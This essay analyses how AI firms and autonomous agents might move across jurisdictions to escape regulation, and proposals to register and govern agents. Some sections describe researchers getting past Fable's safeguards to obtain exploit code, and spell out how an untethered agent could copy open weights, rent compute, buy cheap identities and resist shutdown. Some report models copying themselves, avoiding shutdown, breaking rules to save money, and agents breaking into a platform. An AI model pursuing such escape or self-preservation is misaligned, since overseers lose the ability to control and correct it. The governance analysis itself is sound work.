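In June 2026 the American government acted against one of those companies, San Francisco-based Anthropic, within days of a product launch. On June 9 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defending computer systems.

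Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

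The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night, including Americans.

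The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license to export something and takes effect immediately. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, they had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The legal basis was doubtful. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user only sends and receives text, and never sees the model's weights or code. The department had also classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. But engineers can also, with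 difficulty, reconstruct source code from finished software, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States still exclude finished software. The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23.

A week later the government withdrew the order. It had already let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on June 26, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable new models, and to set aside staff and compute for joint research. Noqta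 (2026), a small technology site, reported that the government warned in its letter lifting the controls that they could return if Anthropic broke its commitments.

The government also influenced a company that had received no such order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) mentions that OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to.

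Anthropic had strong reasons to cooperate. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) lists its federal contracts and its plan to sell shares to the public, both of which an open fight with the administration could have spoiled. Losing them would also be part of the cost of moving if Anthropic ever tried to leave.

The episode supports Redwood's view that the US government can act quickly and that a leading company will obey. But it was an easier test than a real departure would be, because Anthropic had not tried to leave and controlled the servers its customers used. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. A similar order would have done little to restrict an open-weight model that people abroad had already downloaded.

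Even for Fable, the order may have removed the product but left the ability that worried officials available in other models. Anthropic ran the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that all of them could reproduce it. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, so this is not neutral evidence. But if it is correct, the case also supports Nussbaum, since a foreign user who lost Fable could have used a Chinese model for the same task.

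### Austria's invitation

On June 28, while the controls were still in force, the Austrian government published a letter to the European Commission from Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalization. He proposed exploring the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union", citing legal certainty, market access and capital as attractions. According to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026), he did not explain how this could happen and acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible.

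A European subsidiary would not have solved the problem. The order defined foreign nationals to include companies incorporated outside the United States, so Anthropic would have had to cut off the subsidiary too. To serve Europe independently, Anthropic would have had to move the weights there and find enough compute to run them, both among the things Redwood expects the government to block.

The controls ended two days after the letter became public, and Anthropic stayed in the United States. Anthropic had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency to use Mythos, but MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission was still waiting on July 1. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the agency was testing Mythos 5 by September 10. Anthropic had said in June that it was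 coordinating with the American government on access for foreign partners, so the EU could use the model but did not control it.

### Two companies that did move

Langdock, a German start-up, sells businesses access to AI models from several developers. In September 2026 it moved its legal headquarters from the United States to Germany. The move cost millions, and *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (Euronews, 2026) describes it as highly unusual. Langdock said it wanted to become a "European hyperscaler", meaning a very large cloud company.

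Langdock moved its parent company into the EU, where AI law is stricter, so this was hardly an escape from regulation. It shows that changing a legal address can be expensive even for a business that already operates in the destination country. The move put the parent under German law, but Langdock still depends on American suppliers for some of the models it offers. Another order like the one in June could cut off those models regardless of Langdock's legal address.

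Manus went much further, moving its headquarters and main engineers to Singapore by the summer of 2025 and dismissing most of its staff in China. Its Chinese founders had launched an AI agent that March that could do tasks such as research and booking travel, and the American venture capital firm Benchmark soon invested. The move made it easier to deal with American investors and suppliers, since the United States restricts investment in Chinese AI and Anthropic, whose Claude models Manus used, does not sell to China.

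In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion and said that no Chinese ownership would remain. China's commerce ministry said in January that it would check whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In March, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April, China's main economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

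Manus had moved its headquarters, engineers and customer contracts, but China could still act against it. The founders were Chinese citizens who had developed the technology in China, and they were in the country when officials wanted to stop them from leaving. Meta was also exposed because it earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based in China, even though its social networks are blocked there. China may not have needed that leverage, but Meta would have had to consider it.

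Redwood wrote about American powers, and the Manus case suggests that its argument also applies to other governments that treat AI as strategic. But China let the company leave in 2025 and intervened only after a famous buyer had offered a large sum for it. A smaller company that never attracted such a buyer might have escaped intervention.

### Renting the chips instead

A company can also move only its computing abroad and keep its headquarters in place. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but those rules mainly control where the chips go and who buys them, so a Chinese developer can often rent the same chips in another country.

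The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, where the engineers planned to train the model and then bring the results home. In November 2025 the newspaper reported a larger case, in which an Indonesian telecommunications company bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's newest chips and a Shanghai company arranged to use them.

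This is a very pure form of regulatory arbitrage, because little changed except the location of the chips. The data and a few engineers went abroad, while the company, its owners and most of its customers stayed in China.

Several governments could still intervene. Malaysia or Indonesia could forbid such leases, although both want the investment. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips that leave the country, but the rule doesn't cover chips that stay there and serve foreign customers. China can tell its own companies not to use foreign data centers, and it restricts sending personal data abroad. The United States can block Nvidia from selling chips to a data center it distrusts, but it has less power over chips that have already arrived.

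In January 2026 the US House of Representatives tried to close this gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. Rozenshtein observes that the House thought a new law was necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered remote use of American software. The June order against Anthropic therefore looks odd, because the Commerce Department treated a foreigner's remote use of a model as an export while Congress was still considering whether remote use should count as one.

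### The threat to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still under negotiation. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI would have had to give up its European customers to escape the Act.

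Companies have carried out smaller versions of this threat. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new open-weight models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, but continued the rest of its European business. Withholding one product costs a company much less than leaving, so a threat to withhold one is easier to believe.

OpenAI gave a similar warning in August 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047. It wrote that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, answered that it covered anyone doing business in California, so companies could not escape it by moving away. The governor vetoed the bill, but his stated reasons had more to do with its focus on the largest models than with the risk of companies leaving. A year later he signed the lighter SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco.

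In 2025 OpenAI needed California's attorney general to accept its restructuring plan. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state, but the company denied planning to do so. When the attorney general announced that he would not oppose the plan, he listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won. The possibility of leaving evidently had some value in the negotiation, though outsiders can't tell how much. This is consistent with Redwood's argument, because the federal powers it describes would not stop a company from moving to Texas.

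Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, treats warnings that AI companies will move abroad as part of a wider argument that a country must give up safety rules to win a technological race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In a 2025 submission to the American government, for example, Anthropic warned that developers "may be forced to relocate overseas" if the country did not meet their energy needs, though this warning was about electricity rather than safety rules. That November, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in the United States.

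Abiri argues that sacrificing rules for speed makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, regulation seriously slows innovation, and the lead makes a country safer. He disputes all three conditions. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Against the second, he argues that clear rules can attract investment, though much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation.

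If capabilities spread within months, a government gains little from dropping its rules to protect a lead, as Abiri says. But his evidence of rapid spread also supports Nussbaum's worry that one country's rules will not be enough. A company that moved to a laxer country would find it easier to catch up there, and people who wanted to avoid the rules could soon find a comparable model elsewhere.

### What case records leave out

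Journalists report on Anthropic and Manus because the companies are famous and governments intervened. A developer who registers a company in Singapore and rents a few servers in Malaysia doesn't attract that attention. Most known cases therefore involve either a large company or an arrangement that someone exposed. Counting them would probably understate how often firms move and overstate how often enforcement succeeds.

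The records also leave out companies that wanted to leave but decided it was hopeless. If Redwood's argument is right, leading American companies should make almost no attempts to leave. That matches the record, but so would those companies being content where they are. Lehmann and colleagues' tax model suggests a third possibility, because in it governments soften their terms enough that nobody leaves.

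Founders can also avoid relocating a company by starting it abroad. A Chinese entrepreneur who has followed the Manus case might set up in Singapore before there is any technology for China to claim. That company would be as far from Chinese regulators as Manus hoped to be, but it would not appear in any record of relocations.

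## Measurements of how far AI agents can move

A founder who starts a company in Singapore avoids having to move it there later. An AI agent that already operates under one country's rules would have to move its parts abroad or replace them there, as an established firm does. Different parties could block each of these moves.

| Part | In a firm | In an AI agent | Who can block the move |
|---|---|---|---|
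| Know-how | Staff, patents, software | Model weights, with the software and memory around them | The developer, if the weights are secret |
| Equipment | Offices, factories | Rented chips | Chip owners, data-center operators and their governments |
| Money | Bank accounts | The owner's account or a cryptocurrency wallet | Banks, currency exchanges, sellers |
| Identity | Company registration, licenses | Online accounts, phone numbers, cryptographic keys | Registries, platforms, phone companies |
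| Customers | Mostly stay behind | Mostly stay behind | The customers' governments |

### The weights

An agent that runs on a closed model sends its requests to the developer's servers and never has the weights. It can operate from another country, but the developer can still cut it off, as Anthropic did to every user of Fable in June 2026. An agent that runs on an open-weight model doesn't need anyone's permission to copy the weights.

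Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion parameters, and its file takes up 1.56 terabytes. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three and a half hours. The chip maker AMD (2026) ran the model on a single machine with eight of its MI355X chips, though it checked only that the model worked, not its speed. The cloud company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many customers.

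Developers of closed models rarely publish what hardware one copy needs, so their needs can't be compared directly with Kimi K3's. By Redwood Research's estimate, however, a leading AI company would need millions of chips abroad, while an agent that only has to keep running could do so on eight.

An agent that switches from a closed model to an open-weight one gives up some months of progress. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a longer lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The British government's AI safety institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

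The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, so the figure from private tests may be more accurate.

The lag would set back an agent that moves, but it may not be much of a handicap. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. An agent could also move from a data center to someone's desktop computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models from at most a year earlier.

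### The chips

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Where that compute is and who controls it are separate questions, and the available measures are from different dates.

| What researchers measured | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the world's AI computing clusters, by performance | May 2025 | United States about 75%, China 15% |
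| Ownership of the world's AI compute | End of 2025 | Five American companies, 71% |
| Operation of 775 data-center projects outside the United States, by value | Up to autumn 2024 | American companies 48%, Chinese companies 5% |

The location figures come from Epoch AI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) still used the American figure in a June 2026 report that called the American lead fragile. The five owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, whose combined share was 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use. Even the most advanced developers therefore depend on suppliers that an enforcer can reach.

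Redwood's point that American officials can give orders to American companies' foreign data centers matters more if there are many of them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that American companies operated only 18 percent of the foreign projects in its sample, but 48 percent by value, because their projects were large. The estimate is rough because it relies on public announcements, counts planned projects along with finished ones, and probably misses a good deal of Chinese activity. Projects with no identifiable operator made up 36 percent of the value.

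These figures suggest that the United States could make it very hard for a large AI company to find enough compute elsewhere. A single agent would probably be harder to shut out. Even if the owners of 99 percent of the world's AI compute refused to serve unidentified agents, the remaining 1 percent would be 171,000 H100-equivalents. An eight-chip machine like AMD's amounts to roughly 20 H100-equivalents, so that is enough for more than 8,000 such machines, each of which could run many agents at once.

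Rent may be a bigger obstacle than scarcity. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, one such machine would cost about $210,000 a year. An agent could pay much less by buying access to Kimi K3 from a company that already hosts it. That company could cut the agent off, but because the model is open-weight, the agent could look for another host.

### Money and customers

A cryptocurrency payment can cross a border in minutes, and no bank has to approve it. But exchanges can refuse to convert the money, and the companies that issue dollar-linked cryptocurrencies can freeze the coins in a particular wallet.

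Some evidence suggests that agents can attract money. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, describe Truth Terminal, an AI system with its own social media account, which asked for and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Its supporters then launched a cryptocurrency whose total value briefly reached $1 billion. But Truth Terminal had a known creator, the researcher Andy Ayrey, and a gift to a famous experiment is weak evidence that an ordinary agent could earn enough to pay its server rent every month.

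An agent that moves still needs customers, and this part of moving has been measured least. An agent that changes its name to escape a penalty also loses its reputation with its old customers, and how much this hurts the agent depends on how much they valued its record. Early studies of the auction site eBay found that negative comments lowered a seller's prices for some goods, but found no clear effect from positive ones. If buyers of AI services behave similarly, an agent with a bad record would gain by changing its name, and one with a good record might not lose much.

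### What a new identity costs

Many online platforms send a code to a phone number before they open an account, and an industry sells the use of such numbers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. Passing the check cost $0.08 with a Russian number, $0.10 with a British one and $0.26 with an American one. It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification.

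The list price understates the cost because some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large seller and more than 90 percent with another. At the lower rate, and without refunds, a working account costs almost five times the list price, which is still not much.

National rules affect this market. After Russia banned the registration of accounts for other people, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers, but those based in Russia kept offering numbers from other countries.

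Cheap identities weaken penalties. If an actor can abandon a name, a penalty attached to that name costs it no more than a new one does:

expected penalty = chance of being caught × the fine or the cost of a new identity, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a new identity costs 5 and an enforcer catches misconduct half the time. An agent that is caught can buy a new identity instead of paying the fine, so its expected loss from misconduct is 2.5 whether the fine is 1,000 or a million.

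In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what a community can do about this. In their model, members meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. In every round, some members leave for good and newcomers replace them.

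If names are permanent, members can cooperate with everyone except a person who cheated in the previous round. A cheater gains 1 point and then loses 2 by accepting the punishment, so cheating brings no expected gain to anyone who is at least 50 percent likely to be there for the next round. If new names are free, the cheater comes back as a newcomer and escapes the punishment.

In theory, the members could prevent cheating by threatening to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats, but a single malicious member or mistaken keystroke would then end cooperation for good. Friedman and Resnick proved that once such accidents are possible, no arrangement does substantially better than making newcomers "pay their dues", which means that established members take advantage of newcomers, who put up with it to be treated well later.

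A newcomer who meets an established member then gets −1 instead of 1, so a cheater who starts afresh loses 2 points, and so does an honest newcomer. The established member gains only 1 point, so their combined score falls by 1.

An entry fee is the main alternative to granting trust slowly. If misconduct brings in 40 in the earlier example, a new identity has to cost more than 80 to deter it.

| How an actor gets a new identity | Its cost | Expected penalty | Does misconduct worth 40 pay? |
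|---|---|---|---|
| Buys one | 5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Buys one and pays an entry fee of 95 | 100 | 50 | No |
| Buys one and does 19 jobs at 5 below the usual price | 100 | 50 | No |
| Cannot get one, and must pay the fine of 1,000 | – | 500 | No |

Honest newcomers pay the 100 too. One that expected to earn only 60 would stay away, although the community would have gained from having it. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee isn't wasted, since somebody receives the money. A refundable deposit would burden them less, but a newcomer without savings could not raise it.

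Making newcomers earn trust slowly may work less well on AI agents than on people. A person can build only a few reputations at a time, but an agent that can copy itself could open 100 accounts today, build a good record on each through small jobs, and keep 99 in reserve. If new accounts only have to wait, the spares cost the agent almost nothing, whereas with a fee per account it would have to pay 100 times.

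Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single, irreplaceable pseudonym in each community. The issuer would know who had already received one, but encryption would keep it from linking the pseudonym to the person. Honest newcomers would then not have to accept worse treatment until they earned trust. The scheme works only if the issuer can tell whether two applicants are the same person, but it is often unclear what would make two AI agents the same.

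### Why AI agents are hard to count

To illustrate the problem, Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose owner lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-weight agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home has been using a defense contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody can say whose agent approved the connection.

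Investigators could ask which person or company was behind an agent's action. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity, and establishing it resembles a bank's duty to know its customers. An agent is untethered when thin identification fails in practice.

But even an owner who took reasonable care may not have known what the agent would do, so Arbel and colleagues think the law must sometimes penalize the agent itself. This requires "thick" identity, meaning a way to pick out a lasting unit with its own coherent goals. They compare the task to punishing one of two identical twins. If the twins care only about themselves, punishing the wrong one deters nobody. If each is equally happy when either succeeds, one can take the blame while the other keeps the proceeds, so a court has to punish both.

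A court often couldn't tell whether a group of AI agents should count as one actor or several. Copies of an agent may pursue one goal or drift apart as they receive different instructions. Models from different companies may work together closely enough to amount to one actor. An agent can also change gradually, as its owner updates its weights and it accumulates memories, until little of the original remains. Inspecting the model would not settle the matter, because researchers still cannot reliably read a model's goals from its weights.

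If an operator runs 100 copies of an AI agent under 100 names and a platform bans one, the operator loses 1 percent of its capacity until it buys another name. If the platform bans every account that uses the same open-weight model, it punishes thousands of unrelated customers. To get around the problem of counting agents, Arbel and colleagues suggest a type of company that AI systems would run and people would own.

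### Running without help

An agent that left its owner would have to find compute, pay for it and deal with breakdowns for months. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) judged that this was beyond the models of the time. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use, and long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". Agents lost track of their progress on longer tasks and often failed to adapt to unexpected events.

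Part of that assessment is already out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that the length of tasks agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Arbel and colleagues cite measurements by the research group METR in which agents completed tasks of nearly five hours, though with a success rate of only about 50 percent. They add that the doubling time may have fallen to four months. At that pace, five hours in January 2026 would grow to more than 30 by December. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which also took more persistence than the February assessment would suggest.

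The finding on identity checks is also dated, because the test results Bengio and colleagues show for such skills come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which several generations of models have since replaced. An agent may not need to pass a check if it can find a seller that doesn't require one or a person to pass it on the agent's behalf. In laboratory tests, some models have copied themselves to other machines or acted to avoid being shut down.

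Hu and Rong describe services that could make such an agent harder to stop. On some networks, anyone can rent out spare chips for cryptocurrency, and anyone can rent them without permission. Some of these chips have a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change, so an agent could keep its wallet key there. On a platform called Spore.fun, AI agents issue their own cryptocurrencies to raise money and create new agents. Hu and Rong write that the people who launch these agents cannot shut them down on their own.

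The protection has limits. The owner of a machine cannot look inside the sealed area but can still unplug the machine, and the agent then survives only if it has a copy elsewhere. The chip makers also issue the certificates that prove a sealed area is genuine, and the main chip makers are American or British. Much of the hardware that volunteers offer is too small for a model like Kimi K3, so an agent that relied on it would have to use a weaker model.

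### Moved by an owner, choosing for an owner, or on its own

Owners already move AI systems across borders. Chinese engineers did so when they carried their data to Malaysia, and any company can do the same with an agent by renting a server abroad. The agent's mobility makes the move cheaper, but the company is still the one making it.

An agent might instead choose among providers on its owner's behalf. Suppose a clinic tells an agent to process its records as cheaply as possible. The clinic's current provider follows the local privacy law and charges $1,000 a month, while another, in a country without such a law, charges $800. A lawyer's opinion on switching would cost more than a year's savings, so a human manager would probably keep the current provider. An agent could compare providers every day at almost no cost and switch even if no one at the clinic had decided to avoid the law.

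Researchers have observed agents moving work to faster machines when the ones they have are slow, and in the test by Okamoto and colleagues some purchasing assistants broke an environmental rule to save money. It is an inference that agents also switch countries to get lighter rules. If they do, differences between laws that were once too small to exploit could become worth exploiting. The clinic would still be within the law's reach, though, and a court could hold it responsible for its agent's choice.

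Nobody has documented an untethered agent that supports itself for long. Truth Terminal had money and an audience, but also a known creator. The agents on Spore.fun may be beyond any one person's control, but they depend on the network's chips and on people who buy their cryptocurrencies. The possibility of a self-supporting untethered agent can so far only be inferred from the fact that cheap identities, downloadable weights and rentable chips all exist. Income is the hardest part to infer, because an agent paying $210,000 a year for a machine would compete with companies that run better models on cheaper compute and can sign contracts in their own name.

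## Proposals to register AI agents and enforce through their suppliers

An untethered agent cannot sign a contract in its own name or open a bank account, and several writers propose using these limits to govern it. Under their proposals, registered agents could take part in ordinary commerce, and businesses that dealt with unregistered ones would risk a penalty. No government appears to have run such a scheme, so the closest evidence comes from ships, banks and card payments.

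### Money an agent could lose

Cowen and Pearson explore but do not recommend requiring untethered agents to hold capital, an idea modeled on bank capital rules. Banks took fewer risks once they had to put more of their shareholders' money at stake, and agents might do the same. Cowen and Pearson attach three conditions: the agent must keep one identity from the act to the penalty, it must care about money, and its money must be within a court's reach.

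Identity is the hardest condition to meet. An agent is a script that calls one or more models, so the part that makes decisions may not be the part that pays the fine. It is easier to assume that an agent would care about money, because it needs compute to pursue any goal and a fine would leave it less to spend. But it might rewrite its own instructions to ignore fines, or treat them as a price, as some purchasing assistants did in the test by Okamoto and colleagues.

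The amount of capital matters too, because a court can take only what the agent has. Suppose a fraud earns an agent $8,000, which it spends, and costs the victim $50,000. Suppose also that a court catches the agent half the time.

| Capital the agent holds | Expected loss | Does the fraud pay? | Share of the harm a court can repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $5,000 | Yes | 20% |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | No | 40% |
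| $50,000 | $25,000 | No | 100% |

Here, deterrence requires capital of a little over $16,000 and full compensation requires $50,000, and honest agents would have to lock up the same sums. Insurance would be cheaper, as it is for drivers. But insurers set premiums by past claims, and an agent that can drop its name can escape its claims record. An agent that must post capital to register would also have to earn the money while unregistered or borrow it.

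Before 2008, banks reduced the capital they had to hold by moving some assets into conduits. An agent could similarly do its honest work under a registered name and the rest unregistered. Cowen and Pearson accept that determined evaders could escape by using private hardware, stolen credentials and uncooperative suppliers. Their scheme would mainly catch "the agent that was mostly law-abiding to begin with".

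### The duty falls on whoever deals with the agent

If nobody controls an agent, an enforcer cannot order anyone to register it. Broughel therefore reads the proposal as a rule for the agent's suppliers and customers, under which the agent must hold capital to take part in the lawful economy. His case for openly enacted chokepoints applies here too, because an intermediary may be the only party the law can reach when an agent has no owner to fine or office to search.

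Broughel compares agents with email spam, which exists because sending a message is free. A charge of one cent per message would have ended spam, but email had no central point where it could be collected. The few companies that handle most inboxes eventually contained spam with filters. Agents' purchases already pass through companies that bill for them, so he suggests a small fee on every transaction. At one cent each, a household agent that made 50 purchases a month would pay 50 cents, and an operator that made ten million would pay $100,000.

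The operator would owe the same amount under such a fee whether it used one name or 100, so nobody would have to count agents, an advantage Broughel doesn't mention. But the fee would not stop a fraud that earned more than a cent per attempt, and agents that paid each other directly in cryptocurrency could avoid it. Broughel concludes that fully untethered agents would remain mostly out of reach.

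### Six layers and the stateless ship

Shruti Rajagopalan, of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, thinks legal personhood for AI would solve little unless someone can be held responsible for the AI. In a 2026 paper summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she distinguishes agents built and deployed by one firm, agents whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and agents whose developer and deployer can't be identified. She tests five liability doctrines, including negligence and product liability, and finds that all five fail for the third kind.

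Desai and Riedl (2026) are more hopeful about existing law. They argue that agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, can discipline AI agents when combined with good software design. That is plausible for an agent with a known user, but agency law applies only when the agent is acting for someone.

Rajagopalan's alternative has six layers, which she takes from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones, driverless cars and trucking companies. American trucking shows how the layers could fit together.

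| Layer | A trucking company | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Gets a number from the federal regulator | Has a person or company on record behind it |
| Identification | Paints the number on its trucks | Shows its identifier whenever it acts |
| Verification | An inspector looks up the number | A seller checks the identifier |
| Financial responsibility | Usually carries at least $750,000 of liability cover | Has backing in proportion to what it may do |
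| Traceability | Keeps records of drivers, trips and repairs | Leaves a record from launch to shutdown |
| Suspension | The regulator can order it off the road | An official can halt it |

She would treat an agent without a registration like a stateless ship, presumed unlawful, so that any law-abiding supplier could refuse it. Because her proposal relies on suppliers refusing service rather than on seizure, it is closer to port inspections. These have worked better than action against stateless tankers, several of which navies boarded and then let go. Her proposal shares the weakness of port inspections, because an agent might need only one cooperative host.

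Ship arrest, a second maritime comparison, fits AI agents less well. Creditors can have a ship arrested and sold even when its owner is bankrupt or unknown, because the ship is valuable. A copy of an open-weight model is worth almost nothing, since anyone can download another. The creditor would instead have to find the agent's wallet or prepaid compute.

If some agents can evade shutdown and copy themselves, repeated suspensions could also leave a population that is better at evading shutdown. Cowen and Pearson compare an unreliable off switch to an antibiotic that leaves the most resistant bacteria alive.

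### Companies that people own and AI agents run

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, to avoid the problem of counting agents. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and go to court, and it would be responsible for everything that AI systems did with its credentials.

In this system, the owner gives a managing AI a cryptographic master key, which it uses to issue limited permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to read network settings, and another to spend up to $100. A bank would check an agent's signature against a public register in a fraction of a second, without needing to know how many agents the company used. The company could not escape a debt by arguing that an agent had exceeded its instructions.

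The register would name the human owners and record every change of ownership. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, which gives them a reason to use this type of company. Courts could reach their other assets if the owners had underfunded the company or used it to hide fraud. Argentina's plan, by contrast, would make human shareholders optional. Delaware also received a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026, according to Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026).

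An agent would join because it needs compute and other resources, and suppliers prefer customers they can sue. HavenCo's history supports this point, since it had no court to enforce its contracts and depended on its host's goodwill. Arbel and colleagues add that a managing AI would guard its key carefully, because an agent with other goals could spend the company's money. Companies that chose badly would go bankrupt, and the survivors would increasingly behave like single actors that respond to penalties.

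Cowen and Pearson doubt that one agent would stay within one company. If an agent ran 100 companies, a judgment against one would cost it little. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees and the administrative burden would discourage agents from running so many, and that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But shipowners commonly put each vessel in a separate company so that claims against one don't reach the others. A high minimum capital requirement for each A-corp would help, but it would also burden small honest ones.

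An A-corp also cannot solve the case that worries Cowen and Pearson most, an agent with no human owner. An A-corp must have a human owner, so the agent would have to recruit someone, who might own the A-corp only on paper.

### A register that anyone can join

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a register of AI agents with three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration makes it a recognized legal object and offers protections such as limited liability, which courts could withdraw in cases of abuse. Full registration adds a surety bond to guarantee money for claims and a contract, readable by both people and software, for settling disputes. Werbach expects insurers to use the records to price the risks, and the insurance to attract more registrations, without a government mandate.

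Arbel and colleagues think voluntary registration would fall short. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, for example, never had a chance to check its credentials. Some agents would lie, some buyers would want secrecy as much as the sellers, and many businesses would rather not ask. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require registration for agents that deal with the public and make businesses check it. Businesses that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused.

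ERC-8004, launched in January 2026, provides some evidence of what happens when a register has no gatekeeper. It is a set of blockchain registers that let anyone list an AI agent and let clients rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied it on three blockchains until mid-May and counted more than 170,000 registrations. Only 3 percent of the agents on Ethereum had a valid file with a live service address, compared with 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base.

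The ratings were also unreliable. Making or destroying a reputation typically cost between 0.3 and 5.5 cents. On Base, about 91 percent of reviewers behaved like coordinated fakes, and removing their reviews left 87 percent of the rated agents with no valid feedback. Owners can also transfer an entry, so an agent could presumably buy somebody else's good record.

ERC-8004 was not designed to confirm who is behind an agent, so these results are not evidence against registers that do. But they suggest that Werbach's basic tier would achieve little alone. The bond in his top tier is more promising if each identity requires a separate bond, because that would discourage spare identities, as an entry fee does.

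Copies of an agent complicate any register. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each copy an entry linked to its parent's, so that withdrawing the parent's authority would also withdraw that of its copies. This works where systems admit only registered agents, but an agent that copied itself elsewhere would not report the copy.

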